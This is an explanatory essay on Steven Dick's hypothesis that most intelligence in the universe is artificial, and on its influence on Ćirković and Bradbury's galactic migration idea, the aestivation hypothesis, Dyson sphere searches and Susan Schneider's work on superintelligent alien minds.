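# The influence of Steven J. Dick's postbiological universe on Schneider, Ćirković and later writers

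## Dick's argument that most intelligence in the universe is artificial

Steven J. Dick is an American astronomer and historian of science who worked at the US Naval Observatory and later became NASA's Chief Historian. In 2003 he proposed that if intelligence exists beyond Earth, most of it is probably artificial. He argued that biological species invent computers, and within about a thousand years their machines become the main form of intelligence. Since the universe is billions of years old, he reasoned, nearly all intelligent species should be past that point. He called this the postbiological universe, in which the majority of intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood, mostly into artificial intelligence (AI).

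Dick was writing for people engaged in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), who traditionally use radio telescopes to listen for signals that no natural source would make. Frank Drake ran the first modern search in 1960, and NASA had a programme until Congress cancelled it in 1993. Nobody has found a signal, or life of any kind beyond Earth, and Centauri Dreams' *Astrobiology* (2026) gave poor odds of a detection during 2026. The claims about alien minds that follow therefore apply only if such minds exist.

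SETI researchers organise what they do not know with the Drake equation, a product of seven factors that estimates how many communicating civilisations the Galaxy holds:

$$N = R_* \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$$

R* is the yearly rate at which suitable stars form, f_p is the fraction of them with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets in each such system. f_l is the fraction of those planets on which life appears, f_i is the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, and f_c is the fraction of these that produce technology. L is the lifetime of a technological civilisation in years. Astronomers can hope to measure the early factors, but Dick's argument is mostly about L, which is a guess about history.

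The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that the Galaxy is old enough for someone to have settled it many times over, yet we see no sign of anyone. It is traditionally traced to a lunchtime conversation the physicist Enrico Fermi had in 1950, although *SETI in 2020* (2021), a review of the field's literature, puts its roots much earlier. In the 1970s and 1980s, Michael Hart and Frank Tipler used the puzzle to argue that aliens do not exist, since colonists would need only a few million years to fill the Galaxy. Tipler's colonists were self-reproducing machines controlled by a biological species. Dick adopted the idea of such machines and asked what would happen if nobody controlled them any longer.

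### The 2003 paper, step by step

Dick published the argument in *Cultural evolution, the postbiological universe and SETI* (2003), which NASA reprinted in 2009 as *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*. Dick acknowledged predecessors. Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway had warned in 1966 that any society that builds highly intelligent automata must resign itself to their rule, unless it keeps them much less intelligent than itself and also destroys them or wipes their memories at regular intervals. In the same year, Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan ended *Intelligent Life in the Universe* with a chapter on AI and galactic civilisations. Dick thinks the success of that book caused MacGowan and Ordway's to be overlooked. In an oral-history interview, Jon Phillips's *Steven Dick* (2020), he traced his interest in the whole subject to an undergraduate seminar on Shklovskii and Sagan's book. The roboticist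 Hans Moravec was using the word "postbiological" by 1988, for a future Earth on which machines have displaced people. Dick also credits the physicist Paul Davies (1995) and the SETI astronomer Seth Shostak (1998), who has himself argued for machine aliens. Dick thought none of these writers had carried the idea through on a cosmic time scale.

Dick begins by estimating how old other civilisations could be. The universe is 13.7 billion years old in the measurement he used, and Sun-like stars with rocky planets could have existed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence takes five billion years to evolve, roughly as on Earth, it first appeared some 7.5 billion years ago. The same reasoning gives four to five billion years for our own Galaxy. After comparing these figures with other astronomers' estimates, Dick arrives at a maximum age of 1.7 to 8 billion years. The low end does not quite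 belong in this range, because it is Ray Norris's estimate of the median age of a civilisation, not the maximum. The five billion years for evolution are also based on Earth alone. Neither problem matters much, because Dick only needs other civilisations to be more than a few thousand years older than ours.

Civilisations could be old, but Dick's argument also depends on how long they last, a figure known as L. Our own civilisation is the only example, and it has had radio for about a century, so the evidence supports only an L of at least 100 years. Dick thinks the true figure is probably far larger, and doubts that even a nuclear war would send the survivors back to the Stone Age. Natural disasters are a greater concern. An impact big enough to bring down civilisation comes about every 300,000 years, and a mass extinction every few tens of millions of years. Dick puts L between 100 years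 and tens of millions of years for civilisations that cannot survive such events. Those that can, for instance by moving partly into space, might last billions of years.

Dick's argument depends on the claim that cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution. Dick notes that human brains have the same capacity they had 100,000 years ago, while technology changes within a lifetime. The direction of that change follows from what Dick calls the Intelligence Principle, which holds that the central driving force of cultural evolution is maintaining and improving knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Dick supports this partly from everyday life, where people and societies seek knowledge because it gives them an edge, and partly from selection, since cleverer hominids outcompeted the others and a society that declines to improve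 its intelligence endangers itself. AI then takes priority over rival technologies such as genetic engineering, which can raise intelligence only as far as the structure of the human brain allows.

Dick calls the Intelligence Principle a hybrid of two models of cultural change. In the Spencerian model, named after the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, societies move through well-defined stages from simple to complex. In the Darwinian model, culture changes by variation and selection, with no particular direction. The Intelligence Principle is Darwinian in having no fixed stages, but it does have a direction, because people, unlike genes, can set out to become more intelligent. Dick then draws up a table of stages, which is in some tension with the idea that the principle has no fixed ones.

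| L in years | Stage of cultural evolution | What it means for SETI |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Biological | Civilisations are scarce but near our level; a radio search could work |
| 100 to 1,000 | Hybrid of machine and biology (cyborgs) | Searchers need hybrid techniques |
| Over 1,000 | Postbiological | Advanced AI; direct radio contact is unlikely |

L begins with the electronic computer, which on Earth arrived at nearly the same time as radio communication. So although a long L usually helps SETI by giving it more civilisations to find, it also makes the search harder because those civilisations would be stranger. Machines that tolerate vacuum and radiation need not live near Sun-like stars, or on planets at all. Dick expects them to have little wish to talk to beginners like us, though they might want to study us, and might be more interested in receiving our messages than in sending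 any. We could have to try intercepting messages between machines, which we might not be able to understand.

### One civilisation in a million

Dick then argues that biological technological civilisations last about a thousand years, while the universe has had billions of years, so they exist in the proportion of a thousand to a billion, and "only one in a million civilizations are biological".

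The division is correct, but it takes for granted that every civilisation makes the transition and then lasts a billion years. A simple model, offered here as an illustration and not taken from Dick or anyone else, brings this into the open. Suppose technological civilisations arise at a steady rate. Each spends b years in a biological phase. A fraction s of them then become machine civilisations, which last T years, and the rest die out. At any moment the number in each condition is proportional to the time civilisations spend in it, so the biological share is

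$$\frac{b}{b + sT}$$

If b is 1,000 years and T is a billion years, and every civilisation makes the transition (s = 1), the biological share is one in a million, which is Dick's figure. If only one civilisation in a thousand makes the transition (s = 0.001), the share is about one in a thousand. It reaches a half if only one in a million does.

The precise figure therefore means little, because it rises and falls with a quantity nobody knows. The weaker claim, that machines are the majority, is much more robust, at least if T is a billion years. If machine civilisations last ten million years, they are the majority only if more than one civilisation in 10,000 makes the transition. If they last 100,000 years, more than one in a hundred must do so.

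The second assumption, which seems the more serious of the two, is that every civilisation that does not become a machine civilisation dies out. The model assumes this, and so does Dick's division, though he does not mention it. If a fraction r of civilisations instead stay biological and live as long as the machines, the biological share is close to r/(r + s), whatever T is, and long lifetimes no longer help the argument. If as many long-lived civilisations stay biological as become machines, about half are biological. Dick briefly allows for this in the paper's conclusion, where he remarks that in a biological universe the aliens would still be millions or billions of years older than us. The claim that most intelligence is artificial therefore requires old biological civilisations to be rare, and the paper's only reason for expecting this is the Intelligence Principle.

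### Can the machines exist at all?

Dick also assumes what he calls the strong AI position, that it is possible to build machines functionally equivalent to human intelligence. This was contentious in 2003, and Dick cites the philosopher John Searle on the point. He defends the position by arguing that it should prove truer the more time engineers have, and that alien engineers have had plenty, but extra time helps only if such machines are possible at all.

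Dick's assumption that strong AI is possible looks a good deal safer now. He quotes Tipler's 1994 forecast that a machine as intelligent as a human was thirty-odd years away. By late 2026 AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. On Dick's functional reading of strong AI, this is strong evidence that high-level intellectual work does not require a brain. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of his argument. Present systems depend on chip factories, power stations and data centres that people build and maintain, and none has had to keep itself going without people for a year, let alone a million. Their performance also does not settle Searle's objection, which was about whether a program understands anything, however well it performs. And we cannot infer from one species in its first century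 of computing what fraction of species are succeeded by their machines.

### Does culture have a direction?

Dick acknowledges that no theory of cultural evolution is widely accepted, and that even a good one would probably not predict our own future, let alone that of other civilizations. He therefore extrapolates from current trends. But a society might well refuse to let machines replace it, and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama had argued for regulating biotechnology to preserve human nature. Dick answers that such objections may lose their force in the long run as the Intelligence Principle takes effect. This answer assumes that societies cannot resist the move to greater intelligence indefinitely, which is the point in dispute.

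The anthropologist Kathryn Denning reviewed the study of social evolution in NASA's *Cosmos and Culture* (2009), the volume that reprinted Dick's paper. Denning criticized SETI writers in general for tending to fold all human experience into a single narrative, which encourages the idea that every society climbs the same ladder. Most social scientists think instead in terms of many separate lines of development. Specialists have no agreed outline of the course of social evolution and little consensus on how it works. Denning also argued that discussions of L tend to assume that technologies arrive in a set order, despite abundant evidence from the history of technology that they do not.

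Some archaeologists argue that societies develop in a set order. In a 2004 study that Denning examines at length, Peregrine and colleagues found that eight traits formed a nested scale across 20 archaeological cases. Societies with writing also had towns of more than 1,000 people, those with such towns also had political states, and so on down to trade with neighbours. The team compared this scale with the dated record in eight regions of the world, found that the sequence generally held, and concluded that cultural evolution has universal patterns. Denning is not persuaded. An earlier test on a modern society had shown that a nested scale does not reliably predict the order in which traits arose. Fire, farming, writing and steam engines would also nest perfectly, but that would not explain how one led to another. Even if Peregrine's team is right, the scale stops at writing, far short of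 a society that rebuilds its own intelligence.

Dick's argument could still hold if civilisations develop along many lines rather than a single one. Even if only a few lines led to long-lived machines, most intelligence would be artificial as long as all the other civilisations were short-lived. But a biological civilisation might also be old and stable, and the multilinear view gives no reason to think such cases rare.

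John Traphagan, of the University of Texas at Austin, makes a related criticism. In *Equating culture, civilization, and moral development in imagining extraterrestrial intelligence* (2015), a chapter in a book that Dick edited, he asks whether equating the three is anthropocentric. According to the review *out there* (2016), Traphagan argues in a later book that the hopes behind SETI rest on a mainly Western idea of scientific and moral progress. That may explain why a principle of steady improvement appeals to SETI's supporters, but it does not show that the principle is false. Dick could reply that competition between societies works whether or not anyone believes in progress.

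In *Outer space and cyber space*, the theologian Ted Peters (2016) identifies four assumptions behind the search for machine aliens and judges them weak, above all the assumption that evolution has an inner drive toward greater intelligence. Peters notes that evolutionary biologists do not support it. The paper cites Davies, Shostak and Moravec but not Dick, and its objection applies to Dick only in part. Dick's Intelligence Principle concerns societies that already have science and can choose their goals, whereas the biologists' view concerns natural selection. But Dick also uses biology to support the principle, reasoning that brainpower won the contest among hominids and will win in cultural evolution too, and a single case on one planet is weak evidence for that.

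### De Visscher's simulation

Nobody can measure s or T, but one can assume a range for each and calculate the results. Alex De Visscher, a chemical engineer at Concordia University in Montreal, did this in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) with two linked Drake equations, one for biological intelligences and one for artificial ones. A computer drew a random value for each factor from its assumed range, multiplied the values to get N, and repeated this 100,000 times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of possible values for N instead of a single one.

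De Visscher treated building an AI that can communicate between the stars as an extra step beyond interstellar communication, and so gave it a probability of between 0.0001 and 1, compared with 0.01 to 1 for the biological case. Lifetimes range from 100 years to ten billion years for both kinds of civilisation, but the base case has a median of a thousand years for biological civilisations and a million for artificial ones.

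The two counts are roughly equal, with a median of 0.46 biological intelligences and 0.68 artificial ones in the Galaxy. The longer lifetime of artificial intelligences roughly offsets the extra hurdle they face. This ratio is far from a million to one. De Visscher still concludes that the prevalent form of intelligence is very likely artificial, because a run counts as AI-dominated whenever it produces more than one artificial intelligence in the Galaxy, however many biological ones it also produces.

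| Scenario | Median lifetime, biological / AI (years) | Biological dominates the Galaxy | AI dominates | Neither exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1,000 / 1 million | 15.7% | 48.2% | 36.1% |
| Long-lived biology | 1 million / 1 million | 29.1% | 48.0% | 22.9% |
| Long-lived AI | 1,000 / 100 million | 3.4% | 75.0% | 21.6% |

For the whole observable universe, the AI figure is above 99% in all three scenarios. The row for long-lived biology shows how much the result depends on the rule, because AI still "dominates" more often there even though the median count is 68 biological intelligences to 0.68 artificial ones. The ratio is also about a hundred to one at the bottom and top of the distribution. The stated hurdle should produce only about a tenfold gap at the median, so the published counts may understate the number of artificial intelligences. *SETI in 2020* summarises the paper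 as an argument that artificial intelligences should outnumber biological ones in the Galaxy, but only the scenario with long-lived AI clearly has that result.

De Visscher defends the rule on the ground that an AI would spread in long, fast jumps and then fill in the space around each landing, far outpacing the species that built it. This may be true, but the Drake equation contains no term for spreading, and De Visscher calls this part of the discussion "speculative at best". The simulation therefore supports at least one machine civilisation as a reasonable bet under a wide range of inputs, but De Visscher assumes its dominance. De Visscher cites Shostak but not Dick, and addresses the same question in parallel, without reference to the Intelligence Principle.

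### Dick's later statements

Dick has kept the idea but stated it with varying confidence. In the 2003 paper he writes that a civilisation more than a thousand years old has "almost certainly" made the transition, but in the final paragraph he describes only a real possibility that perhaps amounts to a probability. In his 2008 *New Scientist* article, *Don't expect ET to be like us*, he writes that a postbiological universe "seems inevitable". A few lines later he lists the scenario's assumptions: that intelligence drives cultural evolution, that strong AI is possible, that culture makes long-term progress, and that postbiologicals are not themselves subject to cultural evolution. The last assumption is odd, because in 2003 Dick had said that they would be, and that AI might turn out to be a passing stage. He also suggests in the 2008 article that the idea's chief weakness may be that it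 is not bold enough.

Dick's *Astrobiology, Discovery, and Societal Impact* (2018) ends with a chapter subtitled "At Home in the Biological (or Postbiological) Universe", which leaves both options open. Two years later, Dick told Phillips he still thought that aliens may have become postbiological. He thought SETI researchers had mostly ignored the suggestion, probably because they could not see how it would change their use of radio telescopes. The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković did take it up, and used the Intelligence Principle to help explain why we see no aliens.

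## Ćirković's explanation of why we see no one

Ćirković worked on the problem with Robert Bradbury, a technologist in Seattle who had already described "Matrioshka brains", hypothetical computers that would use the whole energy output of a star. Their paper, *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, circulated from 2005 and came out in 2006. They quote the Intelligence Principle in full and adopt it as the likely motive of what they call advanced technological civilisations, meaning societies far beyond ours, whether biological or not.

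Dick's influence is therefore explicit, but he supplied only part of the argument. Ćirković and Bradbury turn his principle about intelligence into a claim about computing. They suggest that, past a certain level of complexity, processing information becomes a civilisation's main concern. Part of the physics dates back to 1971, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that advanced computers would shed their heat into the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

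### Heat as the cost of computing

Better engineering can reduce the heat a computer gives off, but physics sets a minimum for any computer that erases information. Ćirković and Bradbury write the limit as

$$I_{\max} = \frac{E}{k_B T \ln 2} \approx 1.05 \times 10^{16}\,\frac{E}{T}$$

Here I is the number of bits the computer can process with energy E, T is its temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The figure on the right is for energy in ergs, each a ten-millionth of a joule. A computer can process more bits per erg when the surroundings that carry its heat away are colder. Refrigeration does not remove this limit, because the energy used for cooling counts toward the total.

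At 20 K, roughly the temperature of the dust between the stars in our part of the Galaxy, a computer can process at most about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits per erg. At 2.7 K, the temperature of the cosmic background, the maximum is about 4 × 10¹⁵, roughly seven times as many. The limit applies only to steps that erase information. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it, but any real machine has to correct errors, which erases bits.

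Starlight keeps things in the Galaxy warmer than the background, and it weakens towards the edge. Beyond about 65,000 light years from the centre, nearly all the stars lie on one side, so the Galaxy acts like a single distant lamp whose light falls off as the square of the distance R. The heat a body radiates rises as the fourth power of its temperature. Setting the heat absorbed equal to the heat radiated gives

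$$T^4 \propto \frac{1}{R^2}, \qquad T \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{R}}, \qquad \frac{I}{E} \propto \sqrt{R}$$

Moving a body four times as far out therefore halves its temperature and doubles the computation it can do per unit of energy. The gain levels off as the temperature approaches 2.7 K.

The derivation is correct, but the real gain is probably far less than sevenfold. Dust grains are too small to radiate well at long wavelengths, so they stay warmer than a large object would. Ćirković and Bradbury correct for this and still find a considerable rise in efficiency beyond about 33,000 light years. A rough calculation for this report, using their own figures, suggests a much smaller gain. They put the energy density of starlight near the Sun at 7 × 10⁻¹³ ergs per cubic centimetre and that of the background at 4 × 10⁻¹³. A large black object exposed to both, far from any star, would settle at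 about 3.5 K, and moving it out of the Galaxy would improve its efficiency by little more than a quarter. At 65,000 light years, where the square-root rule starts to apply, starlight alone would warm it only to about 2 K, so most of its heat would come from the background and moving it farther out would gain almost nothing.

A working computer also heats itself. A shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance that absorbed all its light would be at about 390 K anywhere in the Galaxy, and would have to be about 1,500 times wider to cool to 10 K. The temperature of the surroundings therefore matters only to a civilisation that spreads a modest amount of power over a very large area.

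### Moving out and staying small

Ćirković and Bradbury derive what they call the migration hypothesis from the heat limit. It holds that advanced civilisations tend to move their computers, and eventually themselves, to the outskirts of the Galaxy. There are also fewer exploding stars there to do damage. Ćirković and Bradbury count even the region's scarcity of heavy elements as an advantage, because stars make these elements wastefully, and most of the energy released escapes into space. A civilisation would do better to start with unburnt hydrogen and run the fusion itself.

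They picture the migrants as compact stores of information that travel slowly and need energy only to speed up and slow down. They say that better efficiency would make up for the energy used on the trip quickly by astronomical standards, but they do not give the calculation, and a gain of a quarter would take much longer to do this than a sevenfold gain. A shortage of building material stops the migrants from leaving the Galaxy altogether. Starlight and ordinary matter in the disc both thin out by a factor of about 2.7 every 10,000 light years. The civilisations should therefore collect in a ring near the edge.

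Once there, they do not spread. Ćirković and Bradbury compare them to city-states, whereas SETI writers usually imagine colonial empires. Ćirković (2008) developed the comparison into a general argument in *Against the Empire*. His city-state lives on the resources of its own planetary system, perhaps with a few neighbouring ones, and puts its effort into doing things better instead of growing.

Ćirković's main argument is about motives. Animals fill new territory and leave many offspring because natural selection favoured those that did. Machines have no genes to pass on, so he thinks these drives would lose their basis, and he finds it inconsistent of futurists to expect posthuman minds to pursue the same biological aims with better tools. He also points to the delays in running anything across interstellar distances, and to the danger that an empire's rulers would turn its forces on their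 own citizens. If he is right, an empty sky is no evidence of a Great Filter, Robin Hanson's term for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation visible across space.

The argument about motives has a serious gap, because natural selection can act on anything that copies itself with variations, and Ćirković expects digital minds to be easy to copy. If a few of them like to spread, their copies will in time occupy most of the places worth occupying, whatever the rest prefer. He mentions that efficient neighbours might restrain any would-be empire-builders, but the city-states would then have to act well beyond their own borders. Ćirković also appeals to human history, in which he says city-states have been far more common than empires. He admits that this is his weakest evidence, and the Greek city-states did expand, founding colonies from Spain to the Black Sea.

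### Must every civilisation do the same?

Ćirković and Bradbury list eight assumptions behind the migration hypothesis. Several are cautious, such as the assumptions that the laws of physics are the same everywhere and that interstellar travel will always be slow and expensive. The eighth, which they call the most controversial, is that advanced civilisations will tend to maximise the efficiency of their information-processing, however different their biology and culture. They defend it by suggesting that a civilisation that has reached the limits of physics will devote itself either to pleasure or to achievement, and will need computing power for either. That would be a reason to want a lot of computation, but greater efficiency is only one way to get it.

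This assumption matters a great deal because Ćirković and Bradbury hold rival explanations to a "non-exclusivity requirement", which means that an explanation has to cover every civilisation without exception. They say that explanations based on catastrophe, including self-destruction, usually fail it. If a hundred civilisations arose separately and each blew itself up, they argue, that would take a hundred unconnected causes, whereas migration needs only a few causes that act on everybody. The physical causes do, but the wish to compute as efficiently as possible is a preference, and one civilisation that preferred to expand could have filled the Galaxy long ago. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) raises the same difficulty for explanations of this kind in general, noting that if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% would leave the puzzle almost unchanged.

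Ćirković recognised the problem in other people's theories. His review *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) describes the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens keep out of sight of newcomers, as assuming that advanced civilisations all follow the same policy. He returned to the whole range of explanations in his book *The Great Silence* (2018).

The migration hypothesis predicts that radio searches aimed at nearby stars will find nothing. They have found nothing so far, but an empty Galaxy would give the same result, so the failed searches give no reason to prefer migration to emptiness. According to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a proper treatment of the scientific uncertainties shows that it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe. Ćirković and Bradbury propose a better test, looking for large-scale engineering around the edges of nearby spiral galaxies.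 A discovery there would strongly support their hypothesis, although these regions are very difficult to observe.

### Opposite behaviour from the same principle

The machines in Dick's postbiological universe do not need planets. According to Universe Today's summary of his argument, they look for the places with the most raw material and energy ("think quasars, not habitable planets"). Ćirković and Bradbury start from the same principle but argue that the machines would settle at the cold, sparse edge of the Galaxy.

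Both kinds of behaviour are compatible with the heat limit. Total computation depends on energy divided by temperature, so a civilisation can increase it by collecting more energy or by moving somewhere colder. A second star like the first would double the computation, while on the rough figures above, moving from the Sun's neighbourhood to the edge of the Galaxy would add about a quarter. If anything, the Intelligence Principle seems to favour expansion. Ćirković and Bradbury's best reply is probably that signals would take years to travel between the parts of a single mind spread over two stars, but this delay would not stop a civilisation made up of many separate minds from expanding.

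Ćirković and Bradbury are closer to Dick on whether the machines would talk to us. Like him, they expect little conversation, and they see no need for it between minds that differ in capacity by a factor of trillions. They add that old civilisations might deliberately leave young ones alone, in case a young one stumbles on a design that the others have missed. The city-states of *Against the Empire* stay at home and do not contact others, but they monitor the Galaxy closely, using tiny probes among other things. Astronomers can infer very little about where to look from the Intelligence Principle alone.

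### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilisation can also get colder surroundings by waiting, because the universe cools as it expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that the background temperature will fall to about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K in 1.4 trillion years and then stop falling. A joule used then would allow 10³⁰ times as much computation as it does today. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy, would support more computation then than the whole observable universe would now.

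They suggest that old civilisations have gathered their resources and gone to sleep until the universe is cold enough. They call this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer. The figure of 10³⁰ is an upper limit. At about 10⁻⁸ K, some 270 billion years from now, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors, so the sleepers might reasonably wake then, with a gain of about 270 million.

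The aestivation hypothesis replaces the city-state as an answer to the Fermi question with civilisations that first expand over a huge volume of space. Sandberg and colleagues write that stay-at-home civilisations might be common but "are not a solid explanation for the Fermi question", because impatient ones could exist alongside them. They also accept that a single unusual civilisation anywhere is enough to defeat an explanation that requires all civilisations to behave alike.

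Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a sleeping civilisation would leave automatic guards to protect its resources, and that these would stop younger civilisations from, for example, launching self-reproducing probes. We might be living inside such a territory. This explanation doesn't require every civilisation to agree, but it does require guards that work for billions of years without our noticing them. It also has consequences that astronomers can check. A civilisation that wanted to save as much mass and energy as possible would try to prevent galaxies from colliding, since collisions throw material out into space, and the effort would be very visible. Nobody has seen this, so they conclude that any sleepers near us must have more modest aims.

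Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the case for waiting is mistaken because a computer does not have to send its waste heat into the sky. The aestivation paper itself cites early work on computing without erasure by Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM. If a civilisation has a hot lump of matter and a cold one, heat flowing between them can drive an engine that moves the disorder in the computer's memory into the cold lump, until the two reach the same temperature. The amount of memory that can be cleared this way does not depend on the temperature of the sky.

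Today's universe is full of such differences in temperature, so a civilisation has no reason to start waiting until it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the sky is, if anything, an extra reason to take over as much of the universe as possible, including the inert parts. Before publishing, they had Sandberg confirm that they had summarised his argument fairly. Their reply seems to rule out aestivation, at least as an account of the present day. It also bears on migration, because Ćirković and Bradbury too assume that the waste heat has to go into the surrounding sky.

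### The search for artefacts

Aliens who send no messages might still build things large enough to see. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a growing civilisation would eventually surround its star with structures that catch all its light. These structures, now known as Dyson spheres, would glow in the infrared. In his 2006 book chapter *Macroengineering in the Galactic Context*, Ćirković named the search for such artefacts the "Dysonian" approach and argued that it should come before listening for signals. He presented this approach partly as a response to Dick's "wake-up call" about postbiological evolution.

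Bradbury, Ćirković and Dvorsky (2011) were more moderate in *Dysonian Approach to SETI*, where they proposed the approach as a complement to radio searches. They recommended four strategies, as listed in Centauri Dreams' *Rethinking SETI's Targets* (2012), including looking for artefacts and studying how postbiological and superintelligent societies might develop. Dick's idea thus became part of a proposal about what astronomers should observe. Astronomers had already been searching for Dyson spheres since at least the 1980s, so his idea did not start that search.

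The newest results come from Project Hephaistos, a search led from Uppsala University in Sweden. In 2024 the team reported seven candidates among about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. All seven were red dwarfs that seemed to give off too much infrared light. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined these seven and three later additions in *Project Hephaistos III*. They found that the stars themselves look normal, with no sign of the youth that usually goes with a dusty disc.

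The extra light appears to come from galaxies far behind the stars. WISE, the infrared satellite behind the survey, cannot separate a star from a galaxy a few arcseconds away (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) used sharper radio images to show that a source close to candidate G is the bright core of a distant galaxy. *Project Hephaistos IV* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) then examined candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. A Dyson sphere would have been too close to its star for the telescope to tell them apart, but the images show a separate galaxy about one arcsecond from each star, which accounts for the excess. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren,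 Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checked every candidate except G against older survey data.

| Candidate | Evidence that the infrared comes from a background object |
|---|---|
| G | Strong, from radio images |
| D, E | Conclusive, from the Webb telescope |
| B, C | Clear, from archival data |
| A | Suggestive |
| F, H, J | Marginal |
| I | None found |

Candidate I has not been ruled out, but its infrared signal was too weak for the original search to accept. The archival check found nothing wrong with it, but had also found nothing wrong with D, which the Webb images then ruled out. Zackrisson and colleagues trace the error to a selection effect. The 2024 team estimated the number of chance alignments using only the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, but some of those stars may have been detected only because a galaxy behind them added its light. *Dyson spheres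 on H-R diagram* (2026) proposes white dwarfs and red dwarfs as the next targets, and calculates that the Webb telescope could detect complete spheres around them out to about 300 light years.

These searches don't test the migration hypothesis very well, because they look for material at about 100 to 300 K, whereas Ćirković and Bradbury expect advanced civilisations to run as cold as they can. In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković even suggests that a perfectly efficient civilisation would be close to invisible. That cannot be quite right for one that uses the whole output of its star, as he assumes there, because it must eventually give off the same amount of energy as heat. Efficiency can lower the temperature of this radiation but not its total power. A shell at 10 K would radiate mostly at wavelengths of about 0.3 millimetres, more than ten times longer than the longest that WISE could detect.

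## Schneider on superintelligent aliens and whether they are conscious

Ćirković and Bradbury tried to work out where machine civilisations would live. Susan Schneider, a philosopher of mind then at the University of Connecticut, asked how such machines would think and whether they would feel anything. NASA had noticed her 2014 *New York Times* essay on *Her*, a film about a man's romance with a highly intelligent computer program, and asked her to speak about alien minds at a conference it sponsored with the Library of Congress. "This is not something I'd thought about before, frankly," she said the following year in UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders ‘Alien Minds’ for NASA*.

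Dick held the Library's chair in astrobiology around that time, as Schneider later did, and he edited the book in which her talk became a chapter. In that chapter, *Alien minds* (2015), Schneider writes that the most sophisticated civilisations will be postbiological, and she cites five works in support: NASA's reprint of Dick's 2003 paper, Ćirković and Bradbury's paper on migration, the Dysonian proposal, and books by Shostak and Davies. Her follow-up chapter, *Superintelligent AI and the Postbiological Cosmos Approach* (2017), cites all five again and uses Dick's word "postbiological" in its title. His influence on her is therefore well documented, at least for the claim that advanced aliens are mostly machines, but her views on consciousness come from a much older debate among philosophers about whether a computer could have a mind.

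### Why the aliens would be superintelligent

Schneider's argument starts from what she calls the "short window observation". According to *E.T. will be a superintelligent robot*, this is the idea that a society that has learned to transmit radio signals is already close to moving beyond its biology. In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020, first published in December 2016), she suggests that the transition may take only a few hundred years. Most other civilisations would be much older than ours, so any that we detected would probably have made this transition long ago.

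Dick allowed about a thousand years for the same transition. Shortening the biological phase to 300 years hardly matters, since it only changes his figure of one biological civilisation in a million to about one in three million. The number of civilisations that make the transition at all matters far more, and Schneider has no more evidence about this than Dick had. She says the only example is humans, who are still biological.

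Schneider explains in more detail than Dick why machines would have an advantage over biological minds. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the transistors in a modern chip switch billions of times a second. The size of the skull and the body's energy supply limit a brain, but a computer can keep growing. A program can run in many places at once, is easy to back up and modify, and can survive conditions that are hard on living things, including interstellar travel. The comparison of speeds is a bit misleading, because a brain has tens of billions of neurons working in parallel. Copying and durability are better reasons to expect machines to dominate over cosmic time, since they affect how long a civilisation lasts.

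Schneider prefers the word "postbiological" to "artificial" because she thinks the line between biological and synthetic is blurred. She would call a creature postbiological if it became superintelligent by enhancing its own neurons, even if few people would call it an AI. Engineers might also build a computer entirely out of biological material. Her category is wider than Dick's, and this partly repairs a weakness in his argument, which depends on old biological civilisations being rare. If civilisations that upgrade their own brains count as postbiological, the only exceptions are those that leave their brains alone for millions of years, and there may well be few of them. But we can infer less about the members of a wider category. A creature with enhanced neurons could not easily copy itself or think at the speed of a chip, and there would be much less reason to doubt that it was conscious.

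Schneider defines superintelligence as the ability to exceed the best human-level intelligence in every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had just published a book on how it might arise on Earth, and she applied the idea to other planets. She told UConn Today that Davies, Shostak and Dick had not discussed superintelligence. This is only partly fair, because the Intelligence Principle sets no limit at the human level, and the Dysonian proposal of 2011, which she cites, had already recommended studying superintelligent societies. Her main contribution is an attempt to use philosophy and cognitive science to describe what such a mind would be like.

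Her most specific claims concern biologically inspired superintelligent aliens, or BISAs. She thinks copying the brain is probably a quick way to build a thinking machine, so many alien machines would have started out as versions of their makers' brains. A review on the blog Conscious Entities lists five tentative conclusions:

- Studying the brains of the species that built a BISA would help us understand how it thinks.
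- It may be able to represent an object in a way that does not depend on the angle of view.
- Its thoughts will have a structure like that of language, with parts that it can combine and recombine.
- It may have one or more "global workspaces", a psychological term for a central store of information that the rest of the mind can use.
- We could understand its mental processes by breaking them down into simpler functions.

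The reviewer was not very impressed and remarked that any intelligent creature would have the second and third features. BISAs might also be stranger than the list suggests, since they could split, merge and copy themselves until it made no sense to ask which one was which.

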